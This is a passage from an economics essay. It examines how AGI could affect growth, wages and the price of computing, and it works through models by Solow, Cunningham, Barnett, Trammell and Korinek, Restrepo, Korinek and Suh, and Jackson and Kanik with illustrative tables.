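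In 1926 the economist Piero Sraffa argued that Marshall's solution applied to very few cases. It requires economies of scale that arise outside the firm but inside its industry, and Sraffa thought these were the rarest kind. Economies inside a firm are incompatible with competition, and economies that spread across many industries change costs and demand elsewhere, so an economist can no longer study one market by itself. Sraffa suggested treating costs as constant for small changes in output, and otherwise starting from the theory of monopoly. He noted that most manufacturers would happily produce more at the current price, but don't because it is hard to sell more without cutting the price or spending more on marketing.

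His objection applies strongly to AI. Cheaper chips reduce costs in every industry that uses them, including the industries that supply chip factories, so the supply curve for chips depends on other curves in the economy. But this is an objection to studying the chip market in isolation. A model of the whole economy, such as von Neumann's, can include these connections.

### Several resting points and lock-in

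Even when external economies allow competition, they can produce more than one equilibrium. Here is an invented industry in which competition keeps the price equal to unit cost, which depends on the whole industry's output.

| Industry output | Unit cost | Amount buyers want at that price |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10.00 | 100 |
| 1,000 | $5.00 | 600 |
| 5,000 | $2.00 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | $1.50 | 15,000 |
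| 20,000 | $1.20 | 20,000 |
| 40,000 | $1.10 | 22,000 |

Output matches demand in three rows, but the match at 5,000 is unstable. If output rises slightly above 5,000, the price falls, more buyers arrive and the industry grows until output reaches 20,000. If output drops slightly below 5,000, the industry shrinks until output reaches 100. The same buyers and technology can therefore lead to low output at $10 or high output at $1.20. A temporary subsidy that pushed output above 5,000 would lower the price permanently.

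The economist Brian Arthur studied how chance determines the outcome when two technologies compete. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gives the example of an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Once enough more drivers use one side than the other, everybody joins them, but nobody could have predicted which side it would be.

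In Arthur's model, buyers arrive one at a time in random order. Half of them naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Suppose B's supporters value it 10 points above A, and each earlier adopter adds one point to a technology. When A leads by more than 10 adopters, even B's supporters choose A, and B never sells again. The same can happen in reverse. Each buyer moves the lead up or down by one with equal probability, so it eventually crosses one of the two limits. If popularity made a technology less useful instead, buyers would switch away from the leader, and each technology would end up with about half the market.

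The technology that wins may be the worse one, and a small tax or subsidy may no longer dislodge it. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) adds that buyers who try to anticipate one another's choices can make the problem worse. According to a FindLaw reference entry, however, lock-in does harm only if a better alternative exists, people know about it and switching would not cost much, and these conditions are hard to meet together.

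Lock-in could affect which chip designs or AI models dominate, and it would make the outcome hard to forecast from supply and demand. A market locked in to one technology has settled firmly, though perhaps on the wrong product, so lock-in does not support the idea that the market never settles.

### Whether prices reach the equilibrium

A proof that equilibrium prices exist does not show that a market will reach them, and Arrow and Debreu said they had not studied whether it would. Léon Walras, who founded the theory, thought that prices would get there by trial and error. According to an Econometric Society account of Arrow's work, Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz realised early that this was hard to prove in general, but from 1958 they proved it for several important kinds of economy.

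Herbert Scarf's *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium* (1960) then described an economy in which it fails. Three people trade three goods. The first owns good 1 and wants goods 1 and 2, the second owns good 2 and wants goods 2 and 3, and the third owns good 3 and wants goods 3 and 1. Each wants the two goods in equal amounts. Every market clears when the three prices are equal, and at no other prices.

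Suppose that good 1 costs $2 and the others cost $1. The owner of good 1 is now richer and buys more of good 2. The owner of good 3 has to pay more for good 1 and can afford less of both goods 1 and 3. There is now a shortage of good 2 and a glut of good 3, but the market for good 1 clears, so its price doesn't fall at first. Good 2 becomes the most expensive, then good 3, then good 1 again. If each price changes in proportion to the shortage or glut, the product of the three prices stays constant, and so does the sum of their squares. Prices that start out unequal can therefore never become equal.

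*Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004) tested this pattern in the laboratory. People traded in a market built on Scarf's example, and average prices circled or converged as the theory predicted. However, the result depends on how prices adjust. Kumar and Shubik found in *Variations on the Theme of Scarf's Counter-Example* (2004) that the same equilibrium can be unstable under one adjustment rule and stable under another. Scarf himself suggested that the usual rule might be wrong, since it leaves out saving and interest, and that his consumers' tastes might be unrealistic.

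In the most important stable case, all goods are gross substitutes, meaning that a rise in the price of one good increases demand for every other. The inputs to AI are not all gross substitutes. A data centre needs chips, electricity and buildings together, so a rise in the price of chips reduces demand for the other two. The best-known guarantee against cycling prices therefore does not apply to these markets, though this does not show that their prices would cycle.

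Von Neumann's economy also has a stability problem, but in quantities rather than prices. Suppose the chip-and-robot economy starts with 400 chips and 310 robots, which is ten robots too many, and producers use everything they have.

| Year | Chips | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 310 |
| 1 | 840 | 580 |
| 2 | 1,480 | 1,360 |
| 3 | 3,960 | 1,720 |
| 4 | 2,920 | 8,440 |

The small surplus grows into large swings, and after year 4 no production plan can use all the robots. Producers who foresaw this would leave ten robots idle in the first year, and the economy would then double every year as before.

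## The standard growth model with AI counted as labour

Von Neumann assumed that an expanding economy would never run short of workers. The standard growth model, which Robert Solow published in 1956, assumes that the supply of workers is limited. People can use their savings to build more machines but not to add workers, so growth in output per person eventually stops unless technology improves. AGI would let investors build labour too. The simplest way to study this change is to count AIs as workers and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

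### A hundred million workers, doubling every year

The economist Tom Cunningham, in *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft from April 2026, starts with 100 million AIs in the United States, each doing as much work as one person, and doubles their number every year. He treats them as perfect substitutes for people and uses the Cobb-Douglas formula with a labour share of two thirds:

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

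L counts people and AIs together, K is all other capital and A is total factor productivity.

Cunningham chose 100 million because about that many chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, a standard data-centre processor, are likely to exist in 2030. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the total sold so far at more than 15 million. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Josh You) finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a yearly doubling is a cautious assumption. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that two years of hardware production could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's best models. The number of AIs is therefore plausible, but Cunningham also assumes that they are AGI, meaning that each could replace a person in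 any job.

If capital stays the same, doubling the labour supply L multiplies output by 2^(2/3), a rise of 59 percent. Cunningham puts the rise in GDP at only a third. The wage is two thirds of output per worker, so it falls by 21 percent when the number of workers doubles.

But doubling the number of AIs doesn't double the workforce while people are still a large part of it. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put the US labour force at 165 million. Adding Cunningham's AIs to it, with capital fixed, gives these yearly changes:

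| Year | AIs (millions) | Total labour | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIs arrive | 100 | +61% | +37% | −15% |
| 1 | 200 | +38% | +24% | −10% |
| 2 | 400 | +55% | +34% | −14% |
| 3 | 800 | +71% | +43% | −16% |
| 5 | 3,200 | +91% | +54% | −19% |

Cunningham's figure of one third is about right for the second year. But by the fifth year there are about 19 AIs for every person, and total labour is nearly doubling each year.

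The labour share in the formula stays at two thirds throughout, but most of it ends up going to the AIs' owners. Human workers' share of national income drops to 42 percent when the AIs arrive and to about 3 percent five years later.

The model also implies that an hour of AI labour earns the human wage, since an employer will pay the same for an AI or a person if they do identical work. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) shows that when AI is a near-perfect substitute for people, the wage and the rental price of AI fall together as AI accumulates and other capital does not. Owners of AI therefore also have reason to worry about a glut of AI labour.

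### When AI outgrows other capital

The short-run argument in Matthew Barnett's Epoch AI essay on wages below subsistence starts from this fall in the wage. Factories can produce the hardware that AIs run on quickly, whereas a country needs years of planning and permits to double its railways. If AI labour multiplies while roads, factories and railways do not, each extra worker adds less than the one before. Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. His guesses are only about wages, and people could still live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity.

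Barnett also rejects the reassurance that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Under the principle of comparative advantage, two parties both gain if each does the work for which it gives up the least other output, even when one is better at everything. This implies that people could find work, but it sets no lower limit on their pay.

In the Cobb-Douglas formula, the wage is proportional to the cube root of capital per worker, so the ratio of labour to capital has to rise a thousandfold to cut the wage by 90 percent. Even if no new capital were built, Cunningham's AIs would take almost 11 years to raise it that much. Output and the return on each existing building and machine would then be 100 times as large. A factory's annual return would rise from about 10 percent to about 950 percent, and it is hard to believe that nobody would invest in more capital at that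 return.

Barnett accepts this point. He calls the simple version of his argument imprecise, because AIs would also help build infrastructure and speed up research. He thinks wages may well rise for many years after AGI arrives, and he bases his long-run pessimism on land and energy instead.

### What happens when capital catches up

Suppose that labour doubles once and capital later doubles too. Every quantity below starts at 100.

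| | Output | Wage | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After labour doubles | 159 | 79 | 159 |
| After capital also doubles | 200 | 100 | 100 |

The wage recovers fully and output doubles. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. If the newcomers have the same mix of skills as the people already there, wages return to their old level once the economy has accumulated enough capital for everyone. If their skills differ, natives as a group gain, although those in some occupations may lose.

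Cunningham's AIs double in number every year, so capital would also have to double every year to keep the wage from falling. If capital is worth 3.5 times yearly output and 5 percent of it wears out each year, doubling it would take investment of 3.7 times yearly output.

Now suppose that people invest a quarter of output and that the AIs cost nothing to build, which Cunningham implicitly assumes. Output grows by 26 percent in the first year, 65 percent in the fifth and 91 percent in the tenth. He is right that output would end up roughly doubling every year, but this would take about a decade, not happen "pretty soon". The wage falls to 44 percent of its old level after five years and 29 percent after ten, then levels off at 26 percent because the return on capital is by then high enough for capital to double every year too. If the AIs ever stopped multiplying, capital would catch up with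 them and the wage would recover.

So this economy approaches a balanced growth path on which the price of AI labour stays constant while its quantity doubles every year. A worker in a rich country could probably survive on 26 percent of the old wage, but the loss would be very large. To prevent that loss, total factor productivity would have to rise about eightfold in the first ten years of doubling if capital grew no faster than it does now. The necessary rise would be smaller if the extra output also paid for more capital. AIs that sped up research might provide some of this productivity growth.

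These results depend heavily on the Cobb-Douglas formula, in which the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is one. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates for the United States between 0.45 and 0.87. At an elasticity of 0.5, with capital fixed, labour has to grow only 7.5-fold to cut the wage by 90 percent, which would take Cunningham's AIs less than four years. His conclusion about growth would not hold even if capital could accumulate. However many AIs there were, output could never exceed about 0.86 times the capital stock, and with a quarter of output invested, growth could not stay above about 16 percent a year. Wages and the earnings of AIs would fall towards zero until nobody wanted to build more AIs.

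Barnett's short-run argument is therefore much stronger than his formula suggests, and Cunningham's growth forecast is weaker. But the estimates describe how firms have combined machines with human workers, and AIs might need less equipment than people do, since an AI that writes contracts, for example, doesn't need an office or a car park.

### Machines that make machines

Cunningham's model takes the supply of AIs as given, whereas Trammell and Korinek consider an economy that has to build them. The 2023 version of their survey concluded that AI which replaces labour in production "typically speeds up growth". The September 2025 revision presents a stronger and more robust result. Automating production alone is enough to raise the growth rate sharply, even if technology never improves again, because machines can make more machines.

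The reasoning needs one equation. Let s be the fraction of output that people save and invest, and d the fraction of capital that wears out each year. Then

change in K = sY − dK

and dividing by K gives

growth of K = s × (Y/K) − d

In an ordinary economy with a fixed number of workers, adding capital lowers Y/K, the output per unit of capital, because each worker has more machines to look after. Growth slows and eventually stops. If machines can do all the work, adding more of them doesn't change Y/K. Output then grows at the same rate as capital, and the equation gives the growth rate of the whole economy as long as s, d and Y/K stay constant.

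With 25 percent of output saved, capital worth 3.5 times annual output and 5 percent depreciation, the model's growth rate is 25/3.5 − 5, or about 2 percent a year. Rich countries already grow at close to that rate, although they need improving technology to sustain it. If capital were worth only one year's output, growth would be 25 − 5, or 20 percent a year.

Saving more has a limited effect. With capital still at 3.5 times output, saving half of all income would give 9 percent growth, and saving all of it 24 percent. Growth becomes very fast only if a dollar's worth of machinery produces much more in a year than it does today. Trammell and Korinek include this condition when they make an exception for the case in which machines replicate slowly.

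The cost of building an AI worker could make that difference. Suppose each person now produces $120,000 a year using $420,000 of capital, and an AI with the same equipment produces as much. Once AIs far outnumber people, owners do best in the Cobb-Douglas case by putting two thirds of their wealth into AIs and one third into everything else. With 25 percent saving and 5 percent depreciation, the results are:

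| Cost of building one AI worker | Capital, including AI, relative to yearly output | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 3.3 | 2.5% |
| $60,000 | 1.8 | 9% |
| $25,000 | 1.0 | 20% |
| $15,000 | 0.7 | 30% |

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the cost at about $15,000, based on 2023 hardware prices and a guess that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. At that cost, growth in their version of the model exceeds 30 percent a year if people save at least a fifth of output. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, the cost is $150,000, and they agree that explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices. They leave out the cost of robot bodies, but mention that industrial robots cost around $100,000 each.

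Depreciation matters almost as much. The $15,000 estimate assumes that chips last three years, so about a third of them wear out each year. If AI hardware depreciates at that rate, growth in the last row drops from 30 percent to about 12 percent, and people would have to save nearly 40 percent of output to restore it. Erdil and Besiroglu make the same calculation and point out that some East Asian countries have saved that much. A rush of orders would also make chips more expensive; how much depends on the elasticity of capital supply.

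Hardware has been getting cheaper for decades, and software improvements let the same chips do more. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold. If each machine can build more machines each year than it could the year before, the growth rate keeps rising. Trammell and Korinek describe robots that double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second.

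Trammell and Korinek show that, under the usual assumptions about how people trade present for future consumption, saving cannot fall fast enough to prevent this acceleration, although people might save less once they are rich. Automation also moves income from workers to owners of capital, who currently save a larger share of their income.

AI workers may be expensive at first, but if wages keep rising and the cost of a robot does not, building robots eventually becomes profitable. Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation is likely to come eventually if machines can do all work at any finite cost. After that, the wage for a job depends on the cost of a machine that could do it. Restrepo (2025) works out this link in terms of computing.

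One special case allows fast growth without workers losing their share of income. In this case, machines can make more machines without human labour, but consumer services still combine capital and labour in a Cobb-Douglas production function. If capital has a one-third share in consumer services and grows by 20 percent a year, consumption grows by a little under 7 percent a year and workers keep two thirds of the income from those services. Trammell and Korinek set the case aside because it requires the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the consumer sector to be exactly one.

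Many forecasts are far lower. Cunningham cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which experts expected rapid AI progress to add only about 1.5 percentage points to yearly growth between 2025 and 2050. RAND simulated a world in which autonomous AI can completely replace human workers and found growth on average 3.8 points higher than in a world where AI only assists them. The equation above would give the same 3.8 points if capital fell from 3.5 to about 2.3 times output, which means an AI worker would cost around $85,000. So forecasts this low are compatible with machines that replicate if the machines are expensive.

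### Land and other fixed inputs

Some inputs cannot grow with investment. Call everything the economy can build R, including AIs and robots, and call the fixed input land. If land receives 5 percent of income in a Cobb-Douglas economy, then

Y = A × R^0.95 × land^0.05

Output per unit of R is inversely proportional to R^0.05, so it halves when R has grown by a factor of 2^20, or about a million. An economy initially growing at 20 percent a year, with capital worth one year's output, would still be growing at 7.5 percent a year at that point.

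Land stops the growth rate from rising without limit, but Trammell and Korinek show that growth could still be much faster than it is now. In the long run, output grows at the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that goes to inputs that cannot be reproduced. Those inputs are now mainly labour, whose share is about two thirds, so 1 percent technological progress gives 1.5 percent growth. If only land were irreproducible, the same progress would eventually give 20 percent growth.

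The outcome for wages is worse. If AIs and people are perfect substitutes and technology does not change, the wage falls in proportion to output per unit of R. Energy use could double about 13 times before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth, and wages would be 36 percent lower in an economy that had grown that much. This is a serious loss, but it would leave wages far above the subsistence level that Barnett predicts.

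His prediction is much easier to defend if land is hard to replace. In the next table, land's share of income again starts at 5 percent, but the elasticity of substitution between land and R varies.

| Elasticity of substitution | Growth in R before output per unit of R halves | Land's share of income by then | Most that output can ever grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000-fold | 5% | no limit |
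| 0.8 | 520-fold | 20% | 160,000-fold |
| 0.5 | 21-fold | 53% | 20-fold |

At an elasticity of 0.5, extra machines soon add very little because each has almost no land to work with. By the time R has grown 21-fold, wages have fallen by three quarters. All three rows begin with the same 5 percent share, so the small share that owners of land and minerals receive today is a poor guide to how soon the limit would take effect.

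Trammell and Korinek note that energy is usually hard to replace over short periods but much easier to replace over long ones. For an economy that doubles every year or two, the lower rows may therefore be a better description than the top one.

Another estimate is based on physical space. Erdil and Besiroglu report that people have built on about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If land use had to grow in step with output, output could grow 67-fold before the land ran out, which would take 16 years at 30 percent a year. Growth could therefore be explosive for a while even under a strict limit, and Erdil and Besiroglu think scarce inputs are unlikely to prevent such a period altogether.

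Barnett argues that wages will fall in the long run because technology cannot improve forever. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress stops, adding more AIs to the same amount of land lowers wages. In earlier agricultural societies, wages stopped falling at subsistence because people died or had fewer children. AIs need only energy and hardware, so competition could push wages below the cost of a person's food. The argument is sound if AIs keep multiplying up to the physical limits, but it doesn't establish when wages would fall, and Barnett's odds for the next 20 or 100 years are a personal guess.

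### Slow adoption and regulation

Output would still soon grow rapidly even if firms took a long time to use all this labour. Cunningham supposes that actual output closes half the gap to potential output every 20 years, or 3.4 percent of the gap each year. If potential output doubles annually, it is 32 times its starting level after five years. Actual output has almost tripled by then, because even a small part of so large a gap is a big increase. After ten years, actual output is growing by 98 percent a year and is at the level potential output reached about four years earlier.

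The arithmetic is right, but Cunningham's rule is doubtful. It assumes that firms can absorb more new output each year simply because there is more to absorb, so that in the tenth year they add 34 times the economy's original output. The half-life was measured on earlier technologies, which spread through an economy of roughly constant size, so it doesn't support that assumption. If firms instead learn from others that already use AI, and the AI-run part of the economy can grow by at most 20 percent a year, the economy's growth never exceeds 20 percent, whatever the potential. The best reason to prefer Cunningham's rule is Byrnes's comparison of AGI with skilled immigrants, who find their own place in an economy.

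Erdil and Besiroglu consider the possibility that AI takes decades to master the harder tasks. If output rose 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth would average 12 percent a year and could stay below explosive rates throughout. They think the delay could plausibly last 30 to 40 years at most, and the same rise over that period would average 26 to 36 percent a year.

Cunningham argues that to hold growth down, regulation would have to restrict output far more tightly than it does now, and that people would have enormous incentives to evade it. This argument works well against rules that reduce output by a fixed fraction of its potential. If potential output doubles every year, a law that permanently cut output by 90 percent would delay growth by little more than three years. To hold growth at 5 percent, governments would have to nearly halve the permitted fraction every year. After ten years,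 the economy would be producing 0.16 percent of its potential.

But governments can also limit quantities. If they approve only a fixed number of new power stations and data centres a year, the limit binds more tightly as demand grows, without any new law. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that AI's large physical footprint makes it easier to regulate, at least until better software lets people do the same work with much less hardware.

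They still judge it unlikely that regulation would prevent explosive growth, because that would take lasting cooperation between governments with strong economic and military reasons to defect. Their main historical example is England, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers got both out anyway, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s. But England was trying to keep a technology from spreading abroad while its own mills expanded freely. The example shows how hard it is to stop other countries from copying a profitable technology, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a government could limit construction on its own territory.

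## Wages and the price of computing as machines take over work

Cunningham's model counts AIs as extra workers and treats all jobs alike. But replacing a nurse may take far more computing than replacing a bookkeeper, and a chip that does one job can't do another at the same time. Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) studies how an economy with AGI would divide work between people and a limited but growing stock of computing. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and joined Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council in May 2025.

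### Which work people keep

In Restrepo's model, people and computers can both do a task, and their contributions add up:

work done = hours of human work + computing used / α

The number α is the amount of computing that replaces one hour of human work on a given task. If no computer can do the task, α is infinite. Restrepo defines AGI as the knowledge that makes α finite for every task, including physical tasks, in which the computer controls a machine. If patients prefer a human therapist, α is higher for therapy but still finite, because Restrepo assumes that enough computing can make up for the missing human touch.

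Restrepo then distinguishes "bottleneck" work from "supplementary" work. An economy cannot keep growing without more and more bottleneck work, unless the price of that work rises without limit. Likely examples are producing food and energy, doing science and keeping order. Supplementary work can stay at the same level, at a modest price, while the rest of the economy grows. Restrepo suggests hospitality, crafts, literature and possibly academic economics as examples.

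Computers eventually take part in all bottleneck work. If only people did one such task, the amount of it would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and its price would rise until using computing for it was worthwhile. This is consistent with comparative advantage, which leads trading partners to specialise, because only the smaller partner has to specialise fully. A very large partner must make some of everything because the smaller one cannot supply enough. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, because so many of them are available to do it that its price never rises enough to justify using computing.

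### The ceiling on a wage

Once computers do some of every kind of bottleneck work, hiring a person has the same effect as adding the computing that would replace them. The wage therefore equals the price of computing multiplied by the amount needed to replace the person. People who do supplementary work that no computer does earn less than the computing to replace them would cost, since at a higher wage their employers would switch to computers.

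In this invented example, an hour of bookkeeping takes 5 chip-hours and an hour of nursing takes 40, including the cost of running a robot.

| Price of a chip-hour | Ceiling on a bookkeeper's hourly wage | Ceiling on a nurse's hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| $8.00 | $40.00 | $320 |
| $2.00 | $10.00 | $80 |
| $0.50 | $2.50 | $20 |

The price of computing puts a ceiling on a bookkeeper's hourly wage, equal to five times the price of a chip-hour. When a chip-hour costs $8, the ceiling is $40, so a bookkeeper who earns $30 an hour is unaffected. Once the price falls below $6, the ceiling drops below $30 and the wage falls in proportion to the price. A nurse who earns $50 an hour is unaffected until the price drops below $1.25. If the price fell to $2 and drug companies then bid it up to $4, the bookkeeper's ceiling would double from $10 to $20.

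Better software lowers the wage ceiling just as cheaper chips do, but only in the jobs it improves. If software cut the computing needed for bookkeeping to 2.5 chip-hours, the bookkeeper's ceiling would halve and the nurse's would stay the same. Workers who can do several jobs end up in the one that takes the most computing to replace, so that job sets their ceiling.

### Growth, wages and the labour share in the long run

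The price of computing in this model is the value of what one more unit can produce. It levels off instead of falling to zero, for the same reason that output per machine stays constant in the standard model once machines can do all the work. If all work is bottleneck work, output is

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is all the computing in the economy, H is the computing that would replace all its workers, and A is the price of a unit of computing. In the long run, output grows as fast as computing does, wages stay constant, and the labour share falls towards zero.

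Wages cannot exceed a share H/(Q + H) of output, where H is the computing power of all human brains and Q is that of all machines. Restrepo puts the world's machine computing power at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. At the lower figure for the brain, 8 billion people have 80,000 times as much computing power as all the machines. Machine computing power would have to double about 16 times before the limit fell to a half, which would take 12 years at the recent pace of one doubling every nine months. At the higher figure, it would take 17 years.

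In this economy, the price of computing settles while the quantity grows without end. But Restrepo assumes this growth and does not model the factories that make chips. If chips kept getting cheaper while each one earned as much as before, growth would accelerate, as Byrnes predicts. Restrepo's model therefore gives a reason for the value of AI to stay high but leaves out falling costs, the other half of Byrnes's argument.

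In *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) worry that computing could instead stop getting cheaper, since chip-making is approaching physical limits. The economy could then settle with a limited amount of computing and many tasks still done by human labour. They also doubt that labour and computing are the only inputs that matter, because rare minerals could hold back growth even with AGI.

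The prediction that wages stop rising also holds only if technology stops improving. When Restrepo lets computers do research as well, each unit of computing produces more every year. If computing grows at rate g, output grows at g(1 + 1/β), where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The price of computing and the wages of production workers then rise at g/β. This is slower than output grows, so the labour share still falls towards zero. For example, with g at 20 percent and β at 4, output would grow by 25 percent a year and wages by 5 percent.

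Restrepo also argues that workers as a group cannot lose from AGI. Some of them could always set up a zone without it and produce what they did before, so wages in the AGI economy must be at least as high as what they would earn in the zone. Restrepo admits that the argument fails if the zone must compete with the AGI economy for land or other scarce inputs. He also compares the AGI economy with one that has no computing at all. Thompson and colleagues point out that today's workers already benefit from partial automation, and that full automation might make them worse off.

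### How wages can rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, show how large that loss could be. They divide all work into small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they would measure by the computing a machine needs to do each task. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. The tasks complement one another, so plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another.

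Automation first raises wages. Machines produce more and more of what they can do, which makes the tasks that only people can do more valuable. But it also crowds workers into fewer tasks. Workers stay scarce only if

capital per worker > share of tasks automated / share not automated

with capital measured so that one unit can do one worker's job. When machines can do 80 percent of tasks, the economy needs more than four units of capital per worker. At 90 percent it needs more than nine, and at 99 percent more than 99. If it has less, the tasks reserved for people cannot keep everybody busy. Some people then have to do the same tasks as machines, and everyone earns what a machine earns. The wage can therefore collapse well before machines can do everything.

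With the numbers from Korinek and Suh's simulations, the wage starts at about 1.4 units of output and falls to 0.5 under full automation, a loss of 64 percent. The wage would also be 0.5 in an economy with no automation. So Restrepo can be right that workers do no worse with AGI than with no computing, even if most lose heavily compared with today.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | Which tasks machines take over | Wages |
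|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Keep rising |
| AGI in 20 years | All of them, at a steady pace | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| AGI in 5 years | All of them, at a steady pace | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many at once, the rest slowly | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

Output grows by about 2 percent a year in the first scenario and eventually by 18 percent a year in the two AGI scenarios. Korinek and Suh took the AGI dates, which are not forecasts, from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who guessed in 2023 that AGI was 5 to 20 years away.

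If the most complex human task has some limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse however much people save. If there is no limit, some tasks always remain for people, but wages still collapse if automation outpaces investment by too much. In the simulated economy, capital can grow by at most 18 percent a year in the long run. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, wages grow by 2 percent a year. Faster automation helps workers at first, and wages grow by 18 percent a year when automation runs at 9 percent. Beyond that point, there is too little capital to keep workers scarce. Wage growth drops to 6 percent when automation runs at 15 percent a year, and wages collapse for good when it exceeds 18 percent.

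In the burst scenario, wages recover because investment catches up, much as they do in the standard model when capital catches up with AI labour. People could also reserve some jobs for humans, such as judge and priest. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing even when machines can do everything.

The outlook for wages is worse if the supply of an input is fixed. In a simulation where 10 percent of income goes to minerals and nobody can produce more of them, capital cannot keep growing. Even under business as usual, wages then peak after about 10 years, and workers stop being scarce after about 25. The simulation leaves out general improvements in technology, which could offset the shortage of minerals.

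### Why the income from AI itself might vanish

Korinek and Suh expect computing to earn very high returns at first, then the same return as any other capital once investors have built enough of it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) presents a model in which AI's share of income goes to zero in the long run, even after AI has replaced human thinking. This result seems to contradict Restrepo's.

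Their production function combines physical capital with thinking, which people or AI can supply. Capital and thinking are complements, because instructions are useless without a machine to carry them out. When AI makes thinking abundant, machines become the bottleneck and their owners receive nearly all the income.

The table illustrates this with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between capital and thinking. Capital stays fixed, people supply 100 units of thinking, and AI is a perfect substitute for human thinking.

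| Thinking done by AI | Output | Capital's share | Workers' share | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 200 | 150 | 75% | 8% | 17% |
| 900 | 182 | 91% | 1% | 8% |
| 9,900 | 198 | 99% | 0% | 1% |

AI's share rises temporarily and then falls, a pattern that Growiec and colleagues also mention. The price of a unit of thinking drops by more than 99.9 percent between the first row and the last, while a unit of capital earns nearly four times as much. Whether AI is cheap or expensive could therefore depend on whether one is pricing the thinking or the machines.

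Part of the disagreement with Restrepo is about how to classify hardware. Growiec and colleagues count computing and robots as physical capital, so "AI" in their model means only software. Restrepo's computing includes the hardware. A data centre's owner would do very well in both models. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) counts AI computing and robots as labour, much as Cunningham does.

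The rest comes from the assumption that thinking and machines are complements. In Restrepo's model, computing can do any task by itself because it includes the energy and control of machines, so no other input becomes scarce. He also assumes that α, the amount of computing a task requires, eventually stops falling, so the economy can then get more AI work only by adding hardware. In the model by Growiec and colleagues, software keeps improving, so the supply of thinking can grow faster than the supply of machines it runs on.

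Their result requires this to continue indefinitely. Elsewhere, however, they assume that capital and thinking grow at the same rate in the long run, in which case AI's share of income would become constant. They also assume that income roughly follows each input's contribution to output, but a company with the only good model could charge the owners of chips much more than that. The prediction is therefore more convincing if many firms offer similar software than if a few AI companies dominate.

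### A market price for AI made by people

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) adds a separate industry that makes and sells AI, which none of the models above has. The industry employs people who could also work elsewhere. The model has three groups of workers: builders, who make AI or use it in other industries; replaceable workers, whose tasks AI can do; and workers such as nurses and managers, who use AI but neither build it nor compete with it.

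Under competition, the price of AI equals its unit cost. If only builders make it, then

price of AI = builder's hourly wage / hours of AI work made per builder-hour

As long as employers use both AI and replaceable workers for the same tasks, this price also equals the replaceable worker's wage. The next table shows the model's results for three groups of equal size and equal importance to the rest of the economy, with all wages starting at 100.

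| AI work made per builder-hour | Price of AI and replaceable worker's wage | Builder's wage | Other workers' wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 69 | 139 | 104 |
| 4 | 46 | 186 | 116 |
| 8 | 30 | 242 | 136 |

Builders become eight times as productive, but the price of AI falls by only 70 percent because builders' wages more than double. The wages of the third group rise in line with total output.

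The ratio of a builder's wage to a replaceable worker's equals the number in the first column, however many people are in each group. Retraining replaceable workers as builders therefore would not narrow the gap, although more people would earn the higher wage. If replaceable workers also help to make AI, for example by testing it, they eventually all leave the jobs that AI can do. Their wages then no longer depend on competition with AI and rise with output again.

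The price also depends on competition among AI companies. A monopolist makes less AI than competing companies would and charges more than the AI costs to produce. The wages of replaceable workers then fall by less, but total output is lower. Jackson and Kanik find that with the right taxes and transfers, all workers would be better off under competition.

In this model, the price reaches an equilibrium for any given level of AI productivity. It moves when productivity changes, but the model does not explain those changes. The model also fits the years before AGI better than the years after, because it assumes that AI can never do all of the builders' work. Jackson and Kanik note that scarce chips, energy, land or data would affect the price in the same way as scarce builders. If AI could replace the builders too, its price would depend on the cost of these other inputs rather than on the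 builders' wages.

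## Growth models in which AI speeds up research

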